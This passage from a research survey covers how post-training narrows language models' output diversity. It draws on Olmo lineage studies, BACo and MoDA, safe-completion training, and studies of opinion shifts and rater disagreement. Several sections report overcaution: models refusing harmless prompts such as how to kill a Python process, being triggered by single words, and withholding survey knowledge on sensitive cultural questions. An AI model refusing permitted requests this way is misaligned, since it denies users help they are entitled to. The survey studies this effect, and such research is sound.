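The selection rule also affects composition. With a yes-or-no reward and random choice among ties, best-of-K keeps the original ratios among safe answers, as do filtering and the KL-regularised optimum. With graded rewards the results differ, because best-of-K uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of the gaps between their rewards. If 51 percent of raters prefer A to an equally likely B, best-of-6 returns A 98.4 percent of the time, while the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.1 returns it 59.9 percent of the time. If 60 percent prefer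 A, best-of-6 still returns it 98.4 percent of the time, and the KL-regularised optimum gives it almost the same share.

Steering towards a broad reward can also change outputs in unintended ways. When Mudgal and colleagues selected for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers became longer. Adding a length penalty restored the original length, but the judge then preferred the new answers less often.

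## Loss of variety across the stages of training

In theory, preference training can push nearly all of a model's probability onto a few favoured answers, even when many others are equally safe. To find out when real models lose variety, researchers need copies saved at each stage of training, which few developers release. The Allen Institute for AI releases these copies for its Olmo family of open models. After pretraining, a typical Olmo model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

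In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among repeated answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. Later studies attributed the loss to different stages, some to DPO and others to SFT.

### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters each. One is the pretrained model, and the other twelve descend from it in three lineages:

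- Think models reason before they answer. They imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then go through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model that has just finished SFT, and uses about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
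- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning starts directly from the pretrained model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, usually with about 500 prompts per task. The main measure of variety is the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The researchers removed the reasoning text first, so the figures describe only final answers. This table shows the average over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

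| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think loses most of its variety during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues place Instruct's sharpest drop at DPO, but in their own figures DPO caused the largest loss on only six of the 15 tasks. The comparison is further complicated because Instruct's SFT began from a model whose variety had already fallen to 38 percent. SFT raised it to 62 percent, and DPO then removed much of that gain. Across all of Instruct's training stages, its largest loss also came from imitating the two teachers.

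The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think, final | Instruct, final | RL-Zero, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of forum posts) | 46% | 59% | 93% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 33% | 26% | 71% |
| XSum (very short news summaries) | 20% | 18% | 94% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28% | 23% | 105% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 31% | 24% | 94% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 38% | 26% | 103% |
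| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| MATH, algebra | 43% | 39% | 95% |
| MATH, geometry | 62% | 51% | 92% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21% | 33% | 99% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 46% | 35% | 76% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 56% | 44% | 92% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| PRISM (contested values) | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 52% | 35% | 89% |

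The models lose variety in meaning more than in wording. On WritingPrompts, Think's score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The stories also improved, and a judge model preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time.

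According to a separate classifier, Think's answers on PRISM still tended to contradict one another, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing different views or was just inconsistent. Their measures also don't show which views disappeared.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety even though it was trained without a KL penalty, the condition under which several theorems predict collapse. This is probably because most of the RL-Zero models changed little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model and 93 percent for Think.

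The researchers also stopped the Think models from reasoning, to test whether the reasoning format was narrowing the answers. They conclude that variety didn't return, which is true for most tasks, but in their results it roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. On TL;DR it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the judge preferred them to the reference summaries 50 percent of the time, down from 98 percent with reasoning, so some of the recovered variety probably consists of bad summaries.

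### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

When a model makes fewer mistakes, its answers become less varied, because wrong answers tend to differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues use the six tasks where software can check the answers. They measure variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the model is producing fewer distinct correct solutions as well as fewer mistakes.

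The last column below divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers, using the figures for the final Instruct model:

| Task | All answers, pretrained → Instruct | Correct answers, pretrained → Instruct | Share of loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
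| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics and less than 10 percent for HumanEval, which roughly match the table. It gives 38 percent for MBPP, which doesn't match the paper's data. The 38 percent may be the share due to removed errors, since 38 and 62 add up to 100.

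The two coding tasks show the same contrast in program structure. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 for Instruct and fell to 0.53 for Think.

The method can compare a model's correct answers only on prompts where the model produced at least two, and for the pretrained model those are mostly the easier prompts. Easy problems may have fewer distinct solutions, and if so, the table understates the narrowing.

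A model's correct answers can also become less varied even when its answers overall do not. One RL-Zero model trained on code raised its success rate on HumanEval from under 20 percent to about 66 percent. Variety among all its answers was slightly higher than the pretrained model's (0.439 against 0.411), but variety among its correct answers fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

Narrowing reduces the benefit of asking a model repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. No comparable check exists for stories or contested values, because nobody can divide the lost answers into errors and legitimate alternatives.

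### Olmo 2 and the branching factor

Khoriaty and colleagues measured the diversity of Olmo 2 7B's answers at four stages of training. Their score measures how unpredictable an answer remains after a separate model has read the others. They drew ten answers per prompt and cut all answers to a prompt to the same length.

| Prompts | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
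| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

In Olmo 2, SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total loss of variety on general instructions and just under two thirds on open-ended requests. DPO causes most of the rest. Instruct's average loss, measured from the pretrained model, splits similarly, with 58 percent at SFT and 35 percent at DPO. Unlike Olmo 2's SFT, however, Instruct's started from a model that had already lost variety.

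The pretrained model received each prompt as plain text, while the later models received it in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The drop at SFT therefore includes any effect of the template as well as the effect of training. The researchers also discarded 111 of 300 prompts because at least one answer was too short, which may have removed questions with brief answers.

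The fall in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 applies only to the very start of an answer. A model that always begins with "Sure" can still write different stories, so the tenfold fall doesn't imply an equal loss of variety in ideas. Yang and colleagues argue that changing the sampling settings has so little effect on trained assistants because few alternative tokens are left for the settings to include or exclude.

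*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) studies another kind of variety, how a pretrained model's answers change with the wording of a request. The researchers used 15 tasks that ask for a random choice, such as a digit or the roll of a die. They worded each task in 100 ways and collected 2,000 valid answers to each wording, at each training stage of Olmo 2 and Tulu 3, another openly documented model family.

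Before SFT, one wording of the prompt might favour the digit 7 and another the digit 1. After SFT, nearly all wordings gave the same distribution, which closely matched one the pretrained model had produced for some wording. The researchers chose that match afterwards from 100 candidates, which guarantees some resemblance but doesn't affect the finding that the wordings came to agree. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability further on the distribution's main peaks, except on the largest range of numbers, 1 to 500.

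No digit is harmful, so exact filtering would have left all these distributions unchanged.

### Default answers and lost steerability

A model that favours one view by default may still express others on request, which would make the narrow default matter less. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training preserves this ability. They call the narrowing of ordinary answers "default collapse" and the ability to adopt a requested view "in-context steerability".

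Their experiments used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which two reasonable options express opposite sides of one of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, using versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

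With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. Steerability declined more gradually. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to. By the end of training, almost no questions were steerable for the Llama models. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were larger when the KL penalty was weaker. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, but it eventually declined too.

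Most failures seemed to reflect lost understanding rather than refusal. When the researchers asked the models which option expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it, performance fell at nearly the same rate as steerability. Brief training on these recognition questions alone raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained default. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery in steerability may be transfer between similar tasks.

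This experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than the Olmo comparisons because only the one-sided training changed. It is also more extreme than ordinary training, which combines many aims and seldom pushes a model towards one side of every question.

### Possible causes in the training data

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss of variety to its two teachers, whose answers cover a small part of the range the pretrained model could produce. They recommend drawing examples from more models. The recovery during Instruct's SFT fits this explanation, but that stage also removed the reasoning traces, added examples of calling software functions and retrained a model whose outputs had already narrowed. An experiment that varied only the number of teachers would test this explanation directly.

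A second possible cause is typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer text that feels familiar. Khoriaty and colleagues, who credit the idea to 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, predicted for this reason that DPO would reduce variety. The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty shows how the bias would work. Suppose the learned reward adds a bonus of a × log p(y) to an answer's real quality r(y), where p(y) is its probability under the unmodified model. With a penalty of strength β, the optimum becomes

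q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp[r(y)/β]

Familiar answers therefore gain share even if all answers are equally good. For example, the safe laboratory stories are 50 percent mysteries, 30 percent romances and 20 percent comedies. If each genre is treated as one answer and a equals β, the shares become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent. If a is ten times β, mysteries make up 99.6 percent. The drop after DPO in both Olmo studies is consistent with this bias, but other features of preference data could also cause the drop.

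Chat templates are a third possible cause. Yun and colleagues reported in 2025 that the template itself reduces variety. This would affect any comparison that uses a template only for the trained models, as the Olmo 2 study does.

### How much of the loss comes from safety training

Neither Olmo study can show how much of the loss of variety comes from safety training. Developers train helpfulness, format, accuracy and safety in the same stages, and both studies measure losses against the pretrained model. Isolating the effect of safety training would require a comparison with a model that had received all the same training except the safety examples, which neither study makes.

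There is good evidence that models can lose variety without any safety data. Dierking and colleagues produced default collapse with questions about cultural values, and the earlier experiments on planning problems did so with rewards for correct solutions. The whole difference between a pretrained model and an assistant should therefore not be attributed to safety. Safety data may still reduce variety, because they often reward one kind of response, such as a cautious answer or a refusal, and one-sided training caused the losses in Dierking and colleagues' experiment.

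*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) varies the safety data used to train LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Training on safety examples alone didn't reduce the model's helpfulness scores, but it made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples largely corrected this, and attacks still rarely succeeded. The result concerns refusals rather than the variety of the remaining answers, and a 2024 experiment on this kind of model is weak evidence about current assistants.

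### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers in one conversation, so that the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. A related method, verbalized sampling, is to prompt the model for a list of possible answers with their probabilities. Neither method requires training, but the answers are no longer independent draws from the model's usual distribution.

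*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the first approach as a baseline for its own method, BACo, which combines a pretrained model with its assistant version. In a preliminary test, ten answers from the pretrained Llama-3-8B had 8.1 distinct meanings on average, while ten from the assistant had 2.6. The assistant's answers scored far higher for quality, 7.6 against 1.3 on a reward model's scale.

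The best-performing version of BACo chooses between the two models as it writes:

1. If the assistant's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant supplies it.
2. Otherwise, if the pretrained model gives no token a probability above a chosen threshold, the pretrained model supplies the next token.
3. In all other cases, the assistant supplies it.

BACo switches between models only at word boundaries. Raising the threshold means the pretrained model generates more of the text, which increases variety but somewhat lowers quality. Across the tests, BACo supplied 32.7 percent of the best trade-offs between variety and quality, while the best prompting method supplied 2.4 percent. The comparison favours methods with an adjustable setting, because each setting they try is another chance to be among the best.

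Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the assistant alone. On open-ended requests, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the assistant's at 2.83, and found BACo's answers more varied 79 percent of the time. On real user conversations, BACo's advantage was smaller, with a quality rating of 3.83 against the assistant's 3.44. A reward model had scored the two sets of answers almost equally, and well below the assistant's 7.6 in the preliminary test. The assistant may therefore have been running at a setting that had already reduced its quality.

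These evaluations measure variety and quality but do not measure harmful output. Wang and colleagues warn that greater variety could increase harmful answers, and they recommend ordinary content filters. The risk may be greatest at the beginning of an answer, where the pretrained model contributes most and an assistant would normally start a refusal.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds variety into training instead. Its method, MoDA, gives one model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt. An answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five answers if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without a role instruction, the model is meant to behave as a normal assistant.

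The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. One of the methods prompts the model to generate a random string and use it to guide its choice. MoDA's accuracy score comes from its normal mode, and its variety and NoveltyBench quality scores come from its six roles.

| Setting | Variety on four open-ended tasks | Accuracy on seven benchmarks | Quality on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, original | 0.164 | 62.9% | 4.58 |
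| Reasoning off, MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 5.47 |
| Reasoning on, original | 0.174 | 75.8% | 4.90 |
| Reasoning on, random strings | 0.230 | 76.3% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning on, MoDA | 0.695 | 76.8% | 3.39 |

MoDA improved all three averages with reasoning off. With reasoning on, variety quadrupled, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third. The gains also depended on the task. When the models proposed future research papers with reasoning off, variety rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and two other training methods did better.

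A version of MoDA without the quality threshold, rewarded only for variety, was the most varied of all, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Giving the untrained model the same role instructions produced much less variety than MoDA. The evaluation included no safety benchmark, so MoDA's effect on harmful answers is unknown.

Training can also increase variety without restoring the pretrained model's distribution. MoDA rewards answers for being far apart, whether or not the pretrained model would have given them. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six, while the six roles named six different books, three of which had the word "night" in the title.

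Dierking and colleagues take an approach closer to Generation with Distributional Control, in which developers choose how often each view should appear. They add a second penalty to the usual training objective, for moving away from the chosen shares. With β for the ordinary KL penalty and τ for the new one, the optimal share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a, where a = τ/(τ + β)

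The relative probabilities of answers within each view stay the same as under ordinary training. In the earlier case where 60 percent of raters preferred A, training at β = 0.1 gave A 98.3 percent of outputs. With an even split as the target, A's share would fall to 88.4 percent at τ = 0.1 and to 60 percent at τ = 0.9.

A judge model rates the position each answer takes, and training adjusts the share of each position across all relevant prompts together. In two preliminary tests with Llama-3-8B, the model's answers moved towards the rewarded side of one cultural disagreement and closer to the chosen mix on another. Because the method controls only the total across prompts, a model could meet the target while always giving the same answer to any particular question.

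## Refusals, opinions and sensitive subjects after training

The most noticeable side effect of safety training is that models refuse some harmless questions. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

These refusals change the mix of subjects a model covers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless questions concern sexual health, and a trained model refuses 40 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It refuses only 5.8 percent of the questions overall, but the share of its answers that concern sexual health falls from 10 to 6.4 percent.

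### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that refusals spread to harmless requests because harmful training prompts contain harmless phrases. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs the whole request with a refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt, keep the rest, and then paraphrase the result more and more loosely. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards at first refused 3.6 percent of the cleaned-up prompts. After training on refusals mixed with general instructions, it refused 71 percent of them and 45 percent of the loosest paraphrases.

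The researchers then replaced about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless examples modelled on the harmful prompts. The table shows refusal rates before training and after training with each kind of harmless data. Both models started without safeguards.

| Prompts | Llama 3, before | Alpaca | Matched | Qwen2.5, before | Alpaca | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
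| General requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Harmless but risky-looking (OR-Bench Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 9.3% | 99.6% | 95.2% |

Shared phrases can't explain why Llama refused 96 percent of mathematics problems. Llama may have learned to answer only prompts that looked like Alpaca's and to refuse everything else. The matched examples almost eliminated those refusals but made the models slightly less safe. The models still refused more than half of the risky-looking prompts.

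A single word can cause a model to refuse a harmless prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one influential word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a less influential word changed it by at most 2. The researchers also added single words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest predicted effect raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did.

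Sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes ranked highest, so harmless questions about abuse or sexual health are probably among the most affected. A benchmark's refusal rate therefore depends partly on its vocabulary. The ranking also varied considerably between models, so two models with the same refusal rate may refuse questions on different subjects.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models refused harmless tasks more often when the prompt didn't require an answer. Without that requirement, Llama 2 13B refused 74 percent of the time on a task about offensiveness, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40 percent of the time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

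### What more safety data did to Llama 2

Meta varied the amount of safety data when it developed Llama 2 in 2023. Its researchers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the model handled harmful prompts much better and its worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

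False refusals nevertheless increased. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

This experiment isolates the effect of safety data better than most later work because Meta kept the helpfulness data the same. But Meta scored the answers with its own reward models and didn't measure which topics or views became rarer.

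### Safe partial answers

Developers have since tried to replace many refusals with answers that leave out only the dangerous part. OpenAI's version, which it used for GPT-5, is called safe-completion training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe its reward as

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help. The model can earn more by giving a general explanation without operational details, or by declining and suggesting a safer alternative.

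OpenAI tested this by training two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and comparing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones.

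That last gain partly reflects the scoring rules, which give a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. OpenAI also averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of answers. Human reviewers avoided both problems by comparing pairs of answers. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30 percent of the time. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's.

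A model that refuses less often after safe-completion training can still have a different output distribution from the original. Like other graded rewards, the safe-completion reward shifts probability among safe answers. Suppose two completely safe answers have helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy makes the first answer's probability relative to the second about 20 times what it was before training. Safe-completion training also makes warnings, general overviews and suggested alternatives more common, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether those answers became more alike.

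Other developers keep the refusal and try to improve it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing the model's decision to refuse.

### Refusals on culturally sensitive questions

A refusal to answer a question about values can hide the views of a particular country or group. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions cover subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

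Fully trained assistants refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones. Among the sensitive questions, refusal rates ranged from 7 percent on racial and ethnic tolerance to 42 percent on LGBTQ+ questions. GPT-5, however, refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones.

The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the country's survey average, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible error. The table shows Olmo 3 32B when the prompt asked it to imagine being a citizen of the country:

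| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled after SFT, while accuracy on answered questions rose and then held steady. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that training mostly suppresses knowledge of these countries' values rather than erasing it, an effect they call the "alignment veto". The training stages mix many kinds of data, so the table can't show that safety examples caused the rise in refusals.

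When the researchers asked in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. Asking how an average citizen would respond reduced refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1 to 17.6 percent and brought answers closer to the national average, but it made them match the spread of opinion within each country less well.

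### Whether the knowledge is withheld or erased

Steady accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that training did not reduce a model's accuracy, because the model's refusals determine which questions are counted. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.67 on each of ten questions, and training lowers its accuracy on five of them to 0.50. If it then refuses exactly those five, its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 0.67.

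One check uses only questions that Olmo 3 7B answered at all four stages. On these, accuracy rose from 0.513 in the pretrained model to 0.581 after DPO, so a changing mix of questions doesn't explain the whole improvement. But this check leaves out every question the final model refused, and any withheld or erased knowledge would be in those questions.

For refused questions, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model gave to the numbered answer options as it began its refusal. The probability-weighted average of the options was closer to the survey than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 compared with 0.690. The advantage fell to 0.025 when they compared refused and answered cases of the same question, but it was still statistically significant.

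This is better evidence for withholding, but it has several weaknesses:

- The comparison holds the question constant but pools models and countries. Palestine had both the highest accuracy and the highest refusal rate, so differences between countries could account for some of the advantage.
- Reversing the order of the options changed one model's score by 0.147 per question on average. The changes went in both directions, but their net effect was still 0.070, nearly three times the advantage.
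- On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the advantage in average opinion disappeared. The refused distributions were still somewhat closer to the full spread of survey answers.
- Among the 17 trained assistants with enough data on the original 29 questions, the refused distribution was closer to the survey in 11, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in six.

Mislabelled refusals don't seem to explain the result. Human reviewers found that 27 percent of a sample of responses labelled as refusals contained an answer, but removing likely errors of this kind increased the advantage to 0.030.

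Experiments on the models' activations show that a model can refuse a question it is able to answer. Changing the strength of a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B moved the refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent, although each setting was tested on only 20 items. In another model, the researchers took activations from when it answered a question about one country and inserted them while it was refusing the same question about another. The model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. However, the inserted activations may have carried information about the first country, and the cases came from only eight questions.

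Zahraei and colleagues say that withholding and erasing probably both occur, with withholding dominant on sensitive questions. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A more direct test would compare the final model's internal probabilities on the questions it refuses with those of the pretrained and SFT versions.

### Where shifts in opinion come from

Training can also change the opinions a model expresses when it does answer, even without any safety data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, disagreed. They trained three pretrained models on 11 mixtures, in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 percent of the data.

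On the subjects covered in training, the models favoured the majority view more strongly than the data did. This amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only the most likely answer. Counting only the most likely answer could exaggerate the effect, because a model that gives one group's answer a probability of 60 percent on every question would be scored as agreeing with that group 100 percent of the time. The effect was strongest when training ended with SFT or DPO, and weaker when it ended with GRPO or when the model reasoned before answering.

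It is surprising that SFT amplifies a preference, since a model that imitated its training data perfectly would reproduce the mix of responses in that data. A second round of SFT on balanced data removed an existing preference, but DPO on the same data left most of it in place.

Ordinary conversation data can also pass on an older model's caution. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that SFT largely determined models' expressed values and that later preference training on a general dataset changed them little. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of user conversations with GPT-3.5, moved strongly towards neutral answers on immigration. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive and barely more neutral. The paper attributes the neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give cautious, refusal-like answers. The effects of training on helpful conversations can therefore be hard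 to separate from those of earlier safety training.

A trained model's political leanings don't necessarily come from assistant training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares Olmo's positions on policy issues with those in its training documents, and finds correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 for the pretrained, SFT and DPO versions. But the documents leaned the same way at every stage, so these correlations can't show which stage produced the model's positions.

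In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour certain sports teams became more supportive of both abortion and gun rights. The original model usually denied having personal beliefs, and the paper suggests that the training may mainly have taught it to express opinions. In that case, part of the measured shift would come from fewer refusals.

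### Answering more often or answering differently

A model can give fewer stereotyped answers because it answers less often or because its answers have changed. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, separates the two. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write short Korean answers with few lists and headings, then tested it on 8,139 ambiguous questions about social groups. The correct response to each was that the answer is unknown. If A is the share of questions the model answers anyway, and L is the stereotyped share of those answers, the stereotyped share of all responses is A × L. The change between two models is then exactly

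change in A × L = (old L × change in A) + (new A × change in L)

The first term comes from answering more or less often, and the second from a different mix of answers.

Han trained control models on the same 519 prompts with the same procedure, changing only the text of the target answers. The original model answered 18.6 percent of the ambiguous questions. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, over three training runs:

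| Target answers | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short and rewritten in the new style | +0.82 | +0.46 to +1.34 |
| Original long answers | −1.53 | −1.60 to −1.39 |
| Original answers cut to the short length | −0.49 | −0.87 to −0.01 |
| Short answers that keep expressions of doubt | −0.48 | −2.52 to +1.71 |

The increase in the first row depends on the form of the target text and isn't a general effect of further training, since the control trained on the original long answers, which the same Qwen model had written, showed the opposite effect. Han couldn't identify which feature of the text was responsible, because shortening the answers also removed clarifying questions and expressions of doubt, and the last version's results varied too much between runs.

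In the first style run, stereotyped responses rose by 1.24 points, 1.15 of them because the model answered more often. A later safety stage reduced stereotyped responses from about 16 percent of the ambiguous questions to about 7 percent, almost entirely because the model answered less often. Han warns against concluding that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because each version answered a different subset of the questions.

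Style training also reduced how often investment advice included required warnings. A strict detector found them in 27.6 percent of cases before training and 6.1 percent after it. Most of this drop came from shorter answers. When Han told both models to write 200 characters or fewer, they did not clearly differ, and at 400 characters or more the gap was only 3 to 5 points. Han couldn't confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of investment answers, so these results are less certain than those on social groups.

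Recognisable bias tests may also understate a model's bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that models with strong safety training gave fewer stereotyped answers on recognisable bias tests but still gave them on less obvious tasks. Grok 4.1, which the paper treats as less safety-trained, gave stereotyped answers on both. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

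Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Not Universal* that a single model's rate of resisting hateful requests varied by as much as 42 percent depending on which group the request targeted.

### Whose ratings define safety

Safety training also depends on who judges the answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the answers. In a regression that accounted for other characteristics, men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

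The researchers then used DPO to train seven models separately on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on white participants' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings, and the difference between training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 4.9 points.

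These figures don't show that one group produces safer models. GPT-4o-mini scored the final answers, so a model trained on ratings close to GPT-4o-mini's standard would have an advantage. Raters within each group also disagreed substantially.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than which group they chose. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 when they kept only the majority rating and 3.9 when they kept only unanimous ones. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. The amount of data may also have mattered, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority ratings, and far fewer unanimous ones. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of training examples would separate the two explanations.

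## Training methods that try to preserve ordinary answers

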